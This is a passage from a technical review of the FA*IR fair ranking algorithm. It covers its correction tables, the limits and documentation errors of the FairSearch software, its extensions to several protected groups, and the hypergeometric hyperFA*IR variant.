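The failure probability can use the same place-by-place approach, without any blocks. Let S(c) be the chance that a fair list has passed so far and has c protected candidates. At the next place, the new value is

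(1 − p) · S(c) + p · S(c − 1)

and the program then sets S(c) to zero for every count below the new minimum. After the last place, the remaining values add up to the chance of passing. For p = 0.5 and k = 1,500, this takes about 600,000 updates, and the program can build the table in the same pass.

### One table for many searches

Reusing the result of the adjustment saves the most computation. Zehlike and colleagues noted in 2017 that the adjustment has to run only once for given settings.

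The search-engine plug-in from *FAIRSEARCH* stores each table under the key (k, p, α). When a search arrives, the plug-in looks for a table with those values and creates one only if none exists. The first search with new settings therefore has to compute the correction, and later ones need only the merge. An operator can also have the plug-in create a table in advance, so that no user has to wait.

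The benefit depends on how often the settings change. An employer who always uses p = 0.4 and shows 50 candidates needs one table. A platform that sets p to the protected group's share of the people matching each search, as LinkedIn did with its quota, could need a new table almost every time. Rounding p to whole percentages limits the number of tables. The documentation on PyPI recommends values of p from 0.02 to 0.98, which makes 97 tables for each k and α. For a single α, covering every k from 10 to 400 would take about 38,000 tables. They would hold 7.8 million small integers in total, or about 16 megabytes at two bytes each.

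A table computed for a long list can't be reused for a shorter one, though, because the correction weakens the requirements at the top as k grows. If an operator used only the first 40 entries of a table for 1,000 places, the test would be more lenient than intended, with a false-alarm rate well below α.

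## Limits of the published software

The main published version of FA\*IR is FairSearch, an open-source package by members of the original team. Its documentation covers only lists of 10 to 400 places, and its search-engine plug-in can return a list that fails the fairness test, but neither limit comes from the algorithm itself.

### What FairSearch contains

FairSearch implements FA\*IR in a Python library, a Java library and a plug-in for Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own data. The plug-in uses the Java library for its calculations. Zehlike and Castillo developed the package with Tom Sühr and Ivan Kitanovski, supported by a research grant from the Data Transparency Lab. Pere Urbón started the plug-in and Kitanovski continued it, according to the Fairsearch documentation.

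The Python library has not had a new release for more than seven years. Kitanovski uploaded all six versions to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, between 22 and 24 February 2019, and the last, 1.0.4, is still current. Its entry is labelled "Production/Stable" and lists Python 3.4 to 3.7, which Python's developers no longer support. The package accepts any version of Python 3, so it may still run on newer ones, but users have to check this.

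The plug-in is harder to keep running because each build is for a particular version of Elasticsearch. The installation instructions in fair-search are for version 6.2.4, which is several major versions behind the current one. Users of a version without a ready-made build have to compile the plug-in from source, and may have to adapt the code first.

### The documented ranges

The Python and Java documentation both give ranges of 10 to 400 for k, 0.02 to 0.98 for p and 0.01 to 0.15 for α. These ranges appear as unexplained comments in the sample code. They exclude some of the team's own 2017 experiments, which used lists of 1,000 and 1,500 places.

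A comment has no effect on how a program runs, so a user who needs k = 500 has to run the library with that value to find out whether it stops with an error, prints a warning or carries on. If it carries on, the user can check the resulting table by simulating fair lists and counting how many fail.

Recursion depth probably doesn't explain the maximum k of 400. By default, Python stops a program that makes more than about 1,000 nested function calls. A program that followed the team's 2020 recursion would make one nested call per block, and a list can't have more blocks than places, so at k = 400 it would stay well below the limit for any value of p. At k = 2,000 and p = 0.5 there are about 950 blocks, so the program could reach the limit.

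Settings within the documented ranges can produce a test that every list passes. With p = 0.02 and α = 0.1, even the uncorrected table requires no protected candidates before the 114th place, so at k = 100 the table would contain only zeros.

For a search engine, 400 places are usually enough. *Rescore search results*, part of Elastic's current Elasticsearch manual, suggests using a slower second method to reorder only the top 100 to 500 documents. The maximum matters more to researchers who want to reorder a whole dataset, or to a university that ranks thousands of applicants.

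### Failure probabilities that disagree

The documentation for both libraries uses the list of twenty as its example, with p = 0.25 and α = 0.1. The versions disagree about how often a fair list fails:

| Source | Uncorrected table | Corrected table |
|---|---|---|
| Python documentation on PyPI | 11.5% | 13.4% |
| Later Python documentation | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Java documentation | 14.7% | 10.5% |
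| Correct value | 14.7% | 10.5% |

The figures on PyPI make no sense together. The corrected table requires less than the uncorrected one, so it can't reject more fair lists.

The 11.5% figure is the failure probability without the last block. It excludes the uncorrected table's third requirement, at position 20, which adds another 3.2 percentage points.

A routine that always skipped the last stretch of the table would explain both figures in the later version of the PyPI documentation. The corrected table has its last increase at the sixteenth place, so its last stretch is places 17 to 20, where a list that has passed so far cannot fail. Skipping that stretch therefore still gives the correct answer, 10.5%. The uncorrected table has an increase at the last place, so skipping the last stretch leaves out a real requirement. The Java library evidently counts this requirement, since fair-search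 lists 14.7%.

The 13.4% figure seems to come from different settings. The PyPI page gives it as 0.13421772800000065, which matches 0.8⁹ to fifteen decimal places. That is the probability of finding no protected candidate in the first nine places when p is 0.2, not 0.25. Someone may have changed p in the example without updating this line. The later documentation corrects the figure, but the PyPI page still has the old one.

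Simulations support the 10.5% figure. Each version of the documentation reports a test of 10,000 random lists. The failure rates under the corrected table were 10.8%, 10.3% and 10.5%. Chance typically moves such a result by about 0.3 points, so all three are consistent with 10.5%, but none is close to 13.4%.

These errors don't affect the tables in the example, which are right in every version. But a routine that skips a final requirement could lead an operator to underestimate the risk of false alarms. With k = 10 and p = 0.5, the table closest to α = 0.1 requires one protected candidate by the fourth place, two by the seventh and three by the tenth. It rejects 11.1% of fair lists, but a calculation that omits the last block gives 9.4%, which is below the 10% that the operator accepted. The error shrinks in long lists, where the last block adds very little.

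The examples also contain simpler mistakes. The installation command on PyPI misspells the package's name as "fairsearcore", and the Java example creates an object called "fiar" but refers to it as "fair", so it won't compile as printed.

### Reordering inside each shard

Elasticsearch splits a large index into shards, separately stored parts that can be on different machines. A search with reordering then works as follows:

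1. Each shard finds its own best matches.
2. Each shard reorders its own top results.
3. The shards send their results to the server that is handling the search.
4. That server sorts everything by score and returns the top of the combined list.

FA\*IR therefore runs in the second step, before the final list has been assembled. Urbón ran into this while building the plug-in, which passed its first tests, but in real searches the results arrived in several batches instead of all at once. In the Elastic forum discussion *Understanding the custom rescore plugin execution flow*, another user explained to Urbón that each shard reorders its own results. That user also pointed to a different plug-in, which reorders once on the server that receives the search, but warned that reordering the final list raises hard questions about speed and splitting results into pages.

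The FairSearch plug-in kept the simpler design. According to the fairsearch manual, FA\*IR runs "in every shard", with k set to the length of the reordered window.

A combined list can fail even if every shard's list passes. Take the table for k = 10 and p = 0.5, which requires protected candidates by the fourth, seventh and tenth places. Suppose two shards each return a list that only just passes, with protected candidates in exactly those places. If the final list takes candidates from the two shards in turn, it looks like this:

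| Places in the final list | Group | Protected so far | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Non-protected | 0 | 1 |
| 7–8 | Protected | 2 | 2 |
| 9–10 | Non-protected | 2 | 3 |

The list fails at the fourth place, and its top ten has two protected candidates instead of three. With five such shards, the first fifteen places would all go to non-protected candidates. Each shard's test tolerates some shortfall due to chance, and combining the lists adds these tolerances together. This can happen in practice because FA\*IR keeps lists close to the minimum number of protected candidates when the scores strongly favour non-protected candidates.

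The final sort by score would also undo promotions unless the plug-in had changed the scores, because a promoted candidate has a lower score than the people they overtake. New scores can preserve the order within a shard, but they don't control how the lists from different shards combine.

Reordering by shard can also move people unnecessarily. Suppose the best ten matches on one shard are all women, the best ten on another are all men, and women and men alternate when the lists are combined by score. The combined list would pass unchanged with p = 0.5. But the second shard's list fails on its own, so FA\*IR would promote lower-scoring women there. The proof that FA\*IR causes the smallest possible losses therefore doesn't apply to the combined list either.

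An operator can avoid this by keeping the index on one shard, if it is small enough. Otherwise, the operator can run two ordinary searches instead of one, for the best k protected candidates and the best k non-protected candidates, and merge the results outside Elasticsearch. Elasticsearch combines the results from all shards before returning each list, so the merging program gets the two sorted queues that FA\*IR needs.

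### Pool size, sorting and pages

The plug-in also needs a candidate pool larger than the list it returns. The sample queries from fair-search and from Zehlike and Castillo set the number of results and the reordering window to the same value. On a single shard, FA\*IR could then reorder those results but couldn't bring in a protected candidate from further down. Fetching extra results, as the fairsearch manual advises, avoids this, for example with 50 results and a window of 10.

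That advice conflicts with a newer way of writing Elasticsearch queries. According to Elastic's *Rescorer retriever*, a search generally returns an error if the window is smaller than the number of results requested. A version of the plug-in for this type of query would need another way to supply the extra candidates.

The version of Elasticsearch that the plug-in was written for imposes two further restrictions. Elastic's *Rescoring* specifies that a search with reordering must sort by relevance score, so a job site that sorts applicants by years of experience would first have to turn those years into the score. According to the same document, developers should also keep the window the same size across pages of results. This matters even more with FA\*IR, because changing the window size changes k and therefore the table.

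### Long lists in practice

The clearest report of slow software is in the documentation for *hyperFA\*IR*, a rival method, which compares the time each program needs to compute the correction. For a list of 2,000 places, the code from the FA\*IR paper's repository took 2,816 seconds, or about 47 minutes, while the rival program took 37 seconds to simulate 100,000 lists. For short lists, the FA\*IR code was slightly faster. The comparison doesn't include details of the computer, so the ratio of 76 to 1 is more informative than the times.

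The team attributes the difference to a linear search for the corrected significance level. But Zehlike and colleagues describe a binary search, so the 47 minutes may reflect the implementation more than the difficulty of the problem. At k = 2,000, the place-by-place calculation described earlier would need about a million updates for each significance level, and a binary search tries only about twenty levels. A program should finish that in well under a minute, even in a slow language.

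An operator with fixed settings would wait 47 minutes only once. But at that speed, computing a table for every whole percentage of p from 2% to 98% would take more than three days.

The software's limits seem to have affected other studies too. It could not handle the photograph rankings of Ahnert and colleagues. This seems to conflict with the successful run at 2,000 places, but Ahnert and colleagues may have used a different version or much longer lists. Ferrara and colleagues may have chosen a k of 400 because it is the documented maximum.

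Capping k can distort comparisons, because a fairness measure for the whole list will favour a rival method that is allowed to reorder every candidate. A researcher can avoid this by computing the table of minimum protected counts separately, since the merge is fast at any of these lengths.

### Other implementations

In *FairRankTune*, Cachel and Rundensteiner (2023) found only two software tools for fair ranking besides their own. These were FairSearch and FARE, which measures fairness but doesn't reorder lists. They criticise both tools for handling only two groups. Their toolkit supports more groups and includes other reordering methods, but not FA\*IR.

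Several larger toolkits include FA\*IR. LensKit, a Python toolkit for recommender systems research, has a version that takes one yes/no protected attribute. It computes the corrected significance and the table in a separate training step, so the delay comes before the first recommendation. This version is in LensKit 2026.1.0, so it is a more current option than FairSearch for Python users.

The Holistic AI version first checks k, p and α. It seems to derive from FairSearch, because its comments still mention "FairScoreDoc", a FairSearch class that it doesn't use. If so, it may share some of FairSearch's limits, and a user should test it before relying on it for long lists. It stores finished tables only in memory, so a program must recompute them each time it restarts, whereas the Elasticsearch plug-in saves them for later searches.

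The librec-auto toolkit for recommender experiments also offers FA\*IR, but the example in its *how to rerank* guide is for a different method, which balances accuracy against diversity. The example tries the values 0.8 and 0.5 for a parameter called "lambda". For FA\*IR, the guide instead specifies "alpha", which is the Type I error rate. A researcher who renamed the parameter but kept the sample values would be accepting an 80% or 50% risk of rejecting a fair list, far above FairSearch's documented maximum of 15%.

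## Rankings with several protected groups

The table of minimum counts covers only one protected group. Zehlike and colleagues (2022) extend FA\*IR to several groups and use a credit example to show why the two obvious shortcuts fail.

A lender ranks credit applicants by score and wants to protect two groups, old black applicants and young white applicants, with p = 0.3 for each group and α = 0.1. The first eight applicants are old and white, the ninth is old and black, the tenth is young and white, and the other protected applicants rank lower.

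The first shortcut is to run FA\*IR once per group. Each run requires one group member by seventh place, so both groups need the same place and there is no rule for choosing between them. If the young white applicant gets it, the run treats the old black applicant as non-protected and moves that person down from ninth place to tenth.

The second shortcut is to merge the groups into one with p = 0.6. The table then requires one more protected candidate by each of the third, fifth, seventh and ninth places. In the paper's example, old black applicants have higher scores than young white ones, so they take the first three of these places and the best young white applicant comes ninth. If a fourth old black applicant had also outscored the young white ones, the top ten would have passed without any young white applicants.

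Young black applicants, whom the example leaves out, may face bias based on both age and race. Zehlike and colleagues therefore treat each combination of attributes as its own group. Two age groups and two races make four groups, three of which are protected here.

### Dice instead of coins

With several groups, a fair list is one that rolling a weighted die could have produced. The die has one side for each protected group and one for everyone else, and each place goes to the best remaining candidate from the group that comes up. For two protected groups, the chance of exactly x₁ and x₂ members in the first i places is

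i! / (x₀! · x₁! · x₂!) · p₀^x₀ · p₁^x₁ · p₂^x₂

where x₀ and p₀ are the count and the probability for the non-protected group. Adding up these chances for every combination with at most x₁ members of the first group and at most x₂ of the second gives F(x₁, x₂; i, p). A prefix passes if F is greater than the significance level.

At the same significance level, this test is at least as strict as either shortcut. Rolls with at most x₁ members of group 1 and at most x₂ of group 2 also have at most x₁ + x₂ protected members in total, so F can't exceed the probability used in the merged test. The same argument applies to each separate test. In the credit example, the merged test requires four protected applicants in the top ten, while the dice test requires five if the groups take turns. The paper's example of a fair list includes six, three from each group.

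### Why a table is not enough

Suppose two protected groups each have p = 1/3 and the level is 0.1. Four rolls have 81 equally likely outcomes, which give the following results:

| Members of groups 1 and 2 in the first four places | Chance of at most this many of each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 6.2% | Fails |
| 2 and 0 | 13.6% | Passes |
| 1 and 1 | 25.9% | Passes |
| 0 and 2 | 13.6% | Passes |

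No single pair of minimums describes this. Requiring one member of each group would reject a list that should pass because it has two from group 1, and requiring only one from group 1 would accept a list that should fail.

A surplus in one group can therefore make up for a shortfall in another, but only up to a point. The chance of rolling no member of group 2 in six places is (2/3)⁶, or 8.8%, so from the sixth place on, the list must include at least one member of group 2, however many members of group 1 it has.

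Zehlike and colleagues store the acceptable combinations in a minimum-count tree, or mTree. Each level of the tree is a place in the ranking, and each node is a combination of minimum counts. The program builds it as follows:

1. Start with a node that requires nobody.
2. At the next place, calculate F for the counts in each existing node.
3. If F is above the level, carry the same counts forward as that node's only child.
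4. Otherwise, try adding one person from each group in turn, and keep every combination that passes.

With p = 1/3 for each group, the tree begins like this:

| Place | Nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| 4 | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
| 5 | (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2), (0, 3) |

Three changes make the tree smaller. If a node has more than one parent, as (1, 1) does at the fourth place, the program stores it only once. If the groups have equal proportions, it also stores only one of each mirrored pair, such as (2, 0) and (0, 2). Finally, it drops the links between parents and children, because Zehlike and colleagues prove that a list passes if it satisfies at least one node at every place.

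It could leave out even more when it only has to check lists. At the fifth place, any list that satisfies (2, 1) or (1, 2) also satisfies (1, 1), so (2, 1) and (1, 2) are redundant.

### Finding the corrected level

As with one group, testing every place raises the false-alarm rate. The tree above rejects 11.1% of fair lists by the fourth place and 16.0% by the fifth.

Zehlike and colleagues found no way to calculate this rate analytically for several groups, so they estimate it. They build a tree, generate 10,000 lists by rolling the die, and count how many fail. They then adjust the level by binary search and repeat the process until the failure rate is close enough to α. To shorten the search, they first correct trees for shorter lists and fit a curve to the results to get a starting value for the long list.

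The estimate is less precise than an exact calculation. In a test with one protected group and k = 1,500, the dice version rejected a colour-blind ranking that the original version accepted. Zehlike and colleagues attribute this to the imprecise correction and recommend the original version when there is only one protected group.

An exact calculation does seem possible for a few groups. Since a list only has to satisfy some node at each place, the place-by-place method for one group carries over. Let S(c₁, c₂) be the chance that a fair list has passed so far with c₁ and c₂ members of the two groups. At the next place it becomes

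p₀ · S(c₁, c₂) + p₁ · S(c₁ − 1, c₂) + p₂ · S(c₁, c₂ − 1)

and the program sets it to zero for combinations that satisfy no node. For k = 100, this takes fewer than 180,000 values for two groups and about 4.6 million for three, so simulation is unnecessary there.

### Choosing a path

To build a ranking, the algorithm sorts each group into its own queue and follows one path down the tree. Where the path branches, it takes the node with the highest F and breaks ties at random. If the list has too few members of some group for that node, the algorithm adds the best remaining one. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring candidate from any queue. (The printed pseudocode never moves on to the next place, so a programmer has to add that step.)

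With p = 1/3 for each group, the choice at the third place is random. If the choice is group 1, the algorithm then chooses (1, 1), with a probability of 25.9%, over (2, 0), with 13.6%, at the fourth place, which keeps the groups balanced. If the proportions differ, the group with the larger p gets the first required place.

The algorithm as described chooses its path regardless of who is already in the list, so it can change a ranking that passes the fairness test. A list with two members of group 1 in the first four places satisfies (2, 0), but the algorithm would still promote someone from group 2 to satisfy (1, 1). The one-group version never makes an unnecessary promotion like this.

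### How the tree grows

Each node can have up to g children, where g is the number of protected groups. Zehlike and colleagues therefore put the tree's maximum size at about gᵏ⁻¹ nodes, and say that building it takes time and memory exponential in k.

That formula describes a tree with all its duplicates. Once the program merges them, the number of nodes at a place can't exceed the number of possible combinations of counts, which grows much more slowly. The table compares the two limits for the largest cases in the paper's experiments and for one that the paper describes as too slow:

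| Protected groups | k | Nodes by the formula | Combinations at the last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 126,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 10¹⁴³ | 4.6 million |
| 5 | 50 | 10³⁴ | 3.5 million |
| 6 | 100 | 10⁷⁷ | 1.7 billion |

Zehlike and colleagues completed the first three cases. They write that the last one, including the correction, "takes several weeks". According to the formula, the first case would be by far the hardest, but the hardest is actually the last, which has the most combinations. For a fixed number of groups, longer lists are manageable up to a point, but each extra group multiplies the work.

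*Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking*, a study by a different team, reports a similar limit. It applied the published code to New York school admissions with three protected groups. The code was too slow for the full data set of about 80,000 students, so the comparison used one district with 2,500. Pool size matters because the study normally selects 5% of students, which is 125 in the district but 4,000 in the whole city.

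The most expensive step is calculating F, which the program may need several times for the same counts. The published code therefore stores each value. Zehlike and colleagues expect a large further gain from a purpose-built function that reuses intermediate results, though it would need a lot of memory. One way to write such a function is to consider only the last roll:

F(x₁, x₂; i + 1) = p₀ · F(x₁, x₂; i) + p₁ · F(x₁ − 1, x₂; i) + p₂ · F(x₁, x₂ − 1; i)

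For the combination (1, 1) at the fourth place, the three earlier values are 13/27, 4/27 and 4/27. Their average is 21/81, or 25.9%, as in the table above. With two groups and k = 100, there are at most about 515,000 such values. With six groups, the values for a single place could fill about 14 gigabytes, so memory would become the problem.

### What an operator can compute in advance

A finished tree depends only on k, α and the minimum proportions. Zehlike and colleagues save every tree they build, including those from intermediate steps of the search, and publish the ones from their experiments. Once a tree is stored, producing a ranking only requires sorting the candidates and filling k places.

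The stored values of F depend only on the proportions, so they can be reused if k or α changes but must be recomputed if a proportion changes. Zehlike and colleagues consider this acceptable because laws and policies tend to set proportions for years at a time. Recomputing the values would not suit a platform that sets proportions separately for each search.

They also suggest using one deep tree for all shorter lists. As with a shortened one-group table, this makes the test too lenient.

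### Results on real data

The experiments used 6,173 people from COMPAS, 1,000 German credit applicants and about 21,000 people who took the LSAT, a US law school admission test. Each experiment ran twice, first with each group's p set to its share of the data, and then with an equal share for every group, including the non-protected one. "Rank drop" means the same as in the 2017 results.

| Data and protected groups | k | NDCG loss: data shares | NDCG loss: equal shares | Rank drop: data shares | Rank drop: equal shares |
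|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, people of colour | 1,500 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 387 | 17 |
| COMPAS, two age groups | 500 | 3.5% | 5.8% | 287 | 182 |
| COMPAS, three groups by age, race and sex | 300 | 1.8% | 18.1% | 38 | 206 |
| German credit, five groups by age and sex | 50 | 1.9% | 16.9% | 5 | 28 |
| LSAT, three groups by race and sex | 300 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 136 | 220 |

The losses are largest when equal shares give a group a much larger part of the ranking than it has of the data. Young white women, for example, made up 1.2% of the COMPAS data, or about 74 people, but had p = 0.25 in the second run. The list had k = 300 places, although Zehlike and colleagues assume that every group has at least k candidates.

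The two age groups show most clearly that merging protected groups can leave one of them out. People under 25 and people aged 25 to 45 were both protected, but the colour-blind top 500 contained nobody under 25, and merging the groups with a total p of 2/3 did not change that. NDCG barely fell, because merging promoted only people aged 25 to 45. The tree did bring in people under 25, but it made some of the room by moving down people in the other protected group, one of whom dropped 116 places.

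Of the twelve combinations of age, race and sex, the researchers protected the three with the least exposure in the colour-blind ranking: young women of colour, young white women and young men of colour. With equal shares, the tree gave these groups almost identical exposure. Merging gave young men of colour about ten times as much exposure as young white women.

Zehlike and colleagues also compared the tree with the Continuous Fairness Algorithm, an earlier method by Zehlike and others that moves the groups' score distributions closer together. In the experiment with two age groups, the algorithm left only one non-protected person in the top 500. That person had ranked 341st by score, yet the algorithm dropped the best non-protected candidate, who had ranked third. The team suspects that the method handles ties badly. FA\*IR avoids this error because it keeps every group in score order.

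In the New York comparison, FA\*IR reduced the overall gap between selected students and the student population from 0.320 to 0.105, while the rival method reduced it to 0.007. But the rival directly minimises this gap, while FA\*IR guaranteed minimums for only three subgroups, so the difference in results reflects the methods' different goals more than how well FA\*IR meets its own.

### Giving up the best ranking

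With one protected group, FA\*IR finds the fair list with the smallest losses. The 2022 version for several groups requires only "high" utility. Several paths can be equally acceptable, and the algorithm takes the most probable one even if another would select people with higher scores.

One objection is that this causes avoidable losses. If the next place could go to either a young white applicant or an old black applicant, the algorithm could choose the one with the higher score, but it may instead rank that person below a lower-scoring member of another protected group.

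Zehlike and colleagues reply that such a comparison assumes the scores mean the same thing in every group. Suppose black women and white women are both protected, but bias lowers black women's scores more. Choosing by score would then favour white women at every branch, even when the black women are equally qualified. Following the most probable path requires only that scores be comparable within each group.

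This is a good reason not to treat the highest-scoring list as the best one. However, the algorithm does not apply it consistently, because whenever the tree does not require a candidate from a particular group, the algorithm compares scores across all the groups and picks the candidate with the highest. The most probable path does not correct for unequal bias either, since it depends on the minimum proportions. With p equal to the groups' shares of the COMPAS data, the path gives the first required place to the 25-to-45 group, although people under 25 have the worst scores.

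The method in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2022) never compares scores between groups. It first picks a random combination of group counts that meets the limits for the top k, then assigns places to the groups at random, and finally fills each group's places with its members in score order. An employer who runs it repeatedly will see different groups at the top.

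### Cheaper methods

The random method is also much faster. Its exact version takes on the order of k² steps times the number of groups, or about 70,000 steps for k = 100 and seven groups. Every list meets the limits for the top k, but the basic version guarantees the limits for earlier prefixes only on average, so a single list could still open with ten people from one group. Gorantla and colleagues describe an extension that adds limits for prefixes. The operator has to supply all the limits, and each person can belong to only one group.

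*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) adds a guarantee for individuals, such as a minimum chance of appearing on the first page. The groups may be separate or nested, as black women are within women, but can't partly overlap, as women and black people do. Each ranking meets the group limits in successive blocks of places. The method gives up some utility. In a common setting with two equally represented groups, it guarantees at least 81% of the best possible utility on average. In tests, it lost at most 6% of utility compared with rival methods.

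Fair rankings are harder to compute when groups can overlap freely. Celis and colleagues give a fast algorithm for this case, but its guarantees are weak. If each person belongs to at most two groups, the ranking has at least a quarter of the best possible value, but it may include up to twice as many members of a group as the upper limit allows. In the worst case, a list capped at 50% men could therefore be all men. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do much better in general as people belong to more groups.

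The method in *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking* adds bonus points to a student's score for each disadvantage. A student with two disadvantages gets both bonuses, so the method doesn't need a separate group for every combination. For the top 5% of New York students, it gave 11.5 points to English learners and 12 to students in special education. It finds these values from samples of about 500 students, so its running time doesn't grow with the pool. But it only reduces the average imbalance and doesn't guarantee a minimum number of protected students at any position in the ranking. Points chosen for the top 5% also worked less well at other cutoffs.

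*Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) changes the scoring formula instead. If a college weights grades and test scores equally, the method looks for the nearest weights that admit enough members of every group, for example 54% and 46%. Groups can overlap, and an intersection such as black women can have its own limits. The same formula scores everyone, which Cai argues may carry less legal risk than adjusting results by group afterwards. The guarantee covers only who is in the top k, not their order, and sometimes no acceptable weights exist. With many groups, tied scores can make the search intractable even when the formula has only two attributes, though the search remains efficient for small k and few groups.

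Some recent work addresses a different task, combining several rankings into one, such as those made by members of a hiring committee. Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison (2022), in *MANI-Rank*, seek fairness for each protected attribute and for their intersections. Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Aggregation*, find the best fair top-k list in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Their method requires groups that don't overlap, and its limits apply only to the top k as a whole, so the members of a protected group who make the list could still all be at the bottom.

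## Small candidate pools and the hypergeometric version

FA\*IR also works poorly when k is large compared with n, the number of candidates in the pool. Its binomial test assumes that each place has the same probability p of going to a protected candidate, but in a real pool that probability changes as people are chosen. Complexity Science Hub's article on the research behind *hyperFA\*IR*, *New Approach Fixes Flaw in Fairness Algorithms*, compares selection to drawing cards from a deck. Suppose 15 of 50 conference applicants are women and the organisers pick at random. If the first five people chosen are all men, the probability that the next is a woman is 15 in 45, or 33%, instead of 30%.

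The difference grows as the pool empties. *hyperFA\*IR* gives the example of ten applicants, three of them protected. With the coin, every place has a 30% chance of going to a protected applicant. In a random draw from the pool, that chance falls to 25% after the organisers admit one protected and one non-protected applicant, because two of the remaining eight are protected. If one applicant from each group is left for the ninth place, the chance is 50%.

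The method therefore defines a fair ranking as a random shuffle of the actual pool.

### The hypergeometric test

In a shuffled pool of n candidates, of whom n_p are protected, the chance of exactly x protected candidates in the first i places is

C(n_p, x) · C(n − n_p, i − x) / C(n, i)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. The numerator counts the ways to choose x protected and i − x non-protected candidates, and the denominator counts all the ways to choose i candidates. As in the binomial test, a prefix fails if the chance of so few protected candidates is at or below the significance level.

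For the pool of ten, with p = 0.3 for the binomial test and a level of 10% at each place, the two tests compare as follows:

| Places | Chance of no protected candidates in a shuffle | Chance of at most one | Minimum, hypergeometric | Minimum, binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.3% | 50.0% | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.3% | 33.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 18.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0% | 6.7% | 2 | 1 |
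| 9 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 3 | 1 |

The last hypergeometric requirement is automatic, since a list of all ten applicants includes all three protected ones.

The binomial test is far too lenient here. Its table rejects 8.2% of lists generated by coin tosses, but it rejects a shuffled pool only if all three protected applicants are in the last three places. That is one of the 120 possible arrangements of the two groups, or 0.8%. An operator who accepted a 10% risk of false alarms would get less than a tenth of that risk, and the test would miss many skewed lists.

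### Why the minimum rises with k

The more of the pool a list includes, the less room there is for luck. The standard deviation of the number of protected candidates in the first k places is

√(k · p(1 − p)) · √((n − k) / (n − 1))

where p is the protected group's share of the pool. The first factor is the binomial value. The second is about 0.95 when the list takes a tenth of the pool, 0.71 when it takes half and 0.32 when it takes nine tenths. Since the test allows a shortfall of a certain number of standard deviations, the allowance shrinks by the same factor.

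*hyperFA\*IR* also cites Werner Uhlmann's 1966 result that, for any count at least one below the expected number, the hypergeometric probability is no larger than the binomial one. Large shortfalls are therefore no more likely in a shuffle than in a series of coin tosses.

For a pool of 100 with 30 protected candidates, again with a level of 10% at each place, the minimums are:

| Places | Expected protected candidates | Minimum, binomial | Minimum, hypergeometric |
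|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| 80 | 24 | 19 | 22 |
| 100 | 30 | 24 | 30 |

The team says the two distributions start to diverge when k exceeds about 10% of n, a rule of thumb from statistics textbooks. The divergence is gradual, and in this example the tests still agree at ten places. Most of FA\*IR's own 2017 experiments were at or below this threshold. The SAT run selected 0.1% of the pool, the COMPAS runs about 6% and the credit runs exactly 10%. But the XING runs ranked all forty people in a pool of forty, so the number of protected people in the full list was fixed before the test began.

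The team also recommends the hypergeometric test when the protected group is small, as in a scholarship programme with 100 applicants, 5 of them protected, and 15 awards. In this example, the choice of test makes little difference. The probability of a top 15 with no protected applicants is 46% under the binomial model and 44% under the hypergeometric one, so such a list passes either test. At a 10% significance level, the binomial test first requires a protected applicant at the 45th place and the hypergeometric test at the 37th, both far beyond the last award. When the protected group is small, the choice of test matters mainly if the list also takes a large part of the pool.

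When the size of the pool is unknown or very large, as with web search, the team recommends the binomial test.

### The bottom of the list

If a full ranking has too few protected candidates in the first k places, it has too many in the last n − k, because every protected candidate is in one group or the other. For example, if only one of the three protected applicants in the pool of ten is in the top six, the other two are in the bottom four.

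A shuffle is equally likely to produce any order and its reverse, so the same distribution describes both ends of the list. The chance of no protected applicants is 8.3% for the top five and for the bottom five. A two-sided test checks for both too few and too many protected candidates. *hyperFA\*IR* proves that a list passes this test on its top k exactly when it passes on its bottom n − k.

A one-sided test like FA\*IR's prevents protected candidates from being concentrated at the bottom of the ranking, but it still allows a bottom made up entirely of non-protected candidates.

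The coin-toss model treats the two ends of a ranking differently because one group can run out early. In the pool of 100 with 30 protected candidates and p = 0.3, coin tosses place all 30 within the first 90 places about 28% of the time, leaving only non-protected candidates for the last ten. A test based on coin tosses would therefore not flag such a list as unusual, although a random shuffle produces one only 2.3% of the time.

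### Finding the correction by shuffling

The hypergeometric test also checks every place, so it needs a corrected significance level, α_c. The team estimates it by simulation:

1. Shuffle the pool N times.
2. In each shuffle, calculate the test value F at every place from the first to the k-th, which is the chance of that many protected candidates or fewer.
3. Record the lowest value in each shuffle, since a list fails if any of its values is too low.
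4. Sort the N lowest values and take the one that a share α of them fall below. This is α_c.

For the pool of ten, it is possible to go through all 120 arrangements instead of sampling them:

| Lowest test value | Arrangements | Share with this value or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 3.3% | 3 | 3.3% |
| 6.7% | 6 | 8.3% |
| 8.3% | 5 | 12.5% |
| Higher | 105 | 100% |

With α = 10%, α_c must be just below 8.3%, because a test that also rejected lists with a lowest value of exactly 8.3% would reject 12.5% of fair lists. The corrected table requires one protected applicant by the sixth place and two by the eighth, and rejects 10 of the 120 arrangements. The greedy merge uses this table in place of the binomial one.

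The fairness score of any list is the share of the same shuffles whose lowest value is at or below the list's own. A list fails if its score is below α. The shuffles also work for every shorter list from the same pool, because the program only needs to take the minimum over fewer places.

### How many shuffles

Each shuffle takes about k steps if the test values are already available, so the simulation takes O(N · k) steps. To choose N, *hyperFA\*IR* uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a distribution estimated from a sample can be from the true one. With a probability of at least 1 − β, the error is nowhere larger than

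ε = √(ln(2/β) / (2N))

Solving for N gives

N = ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

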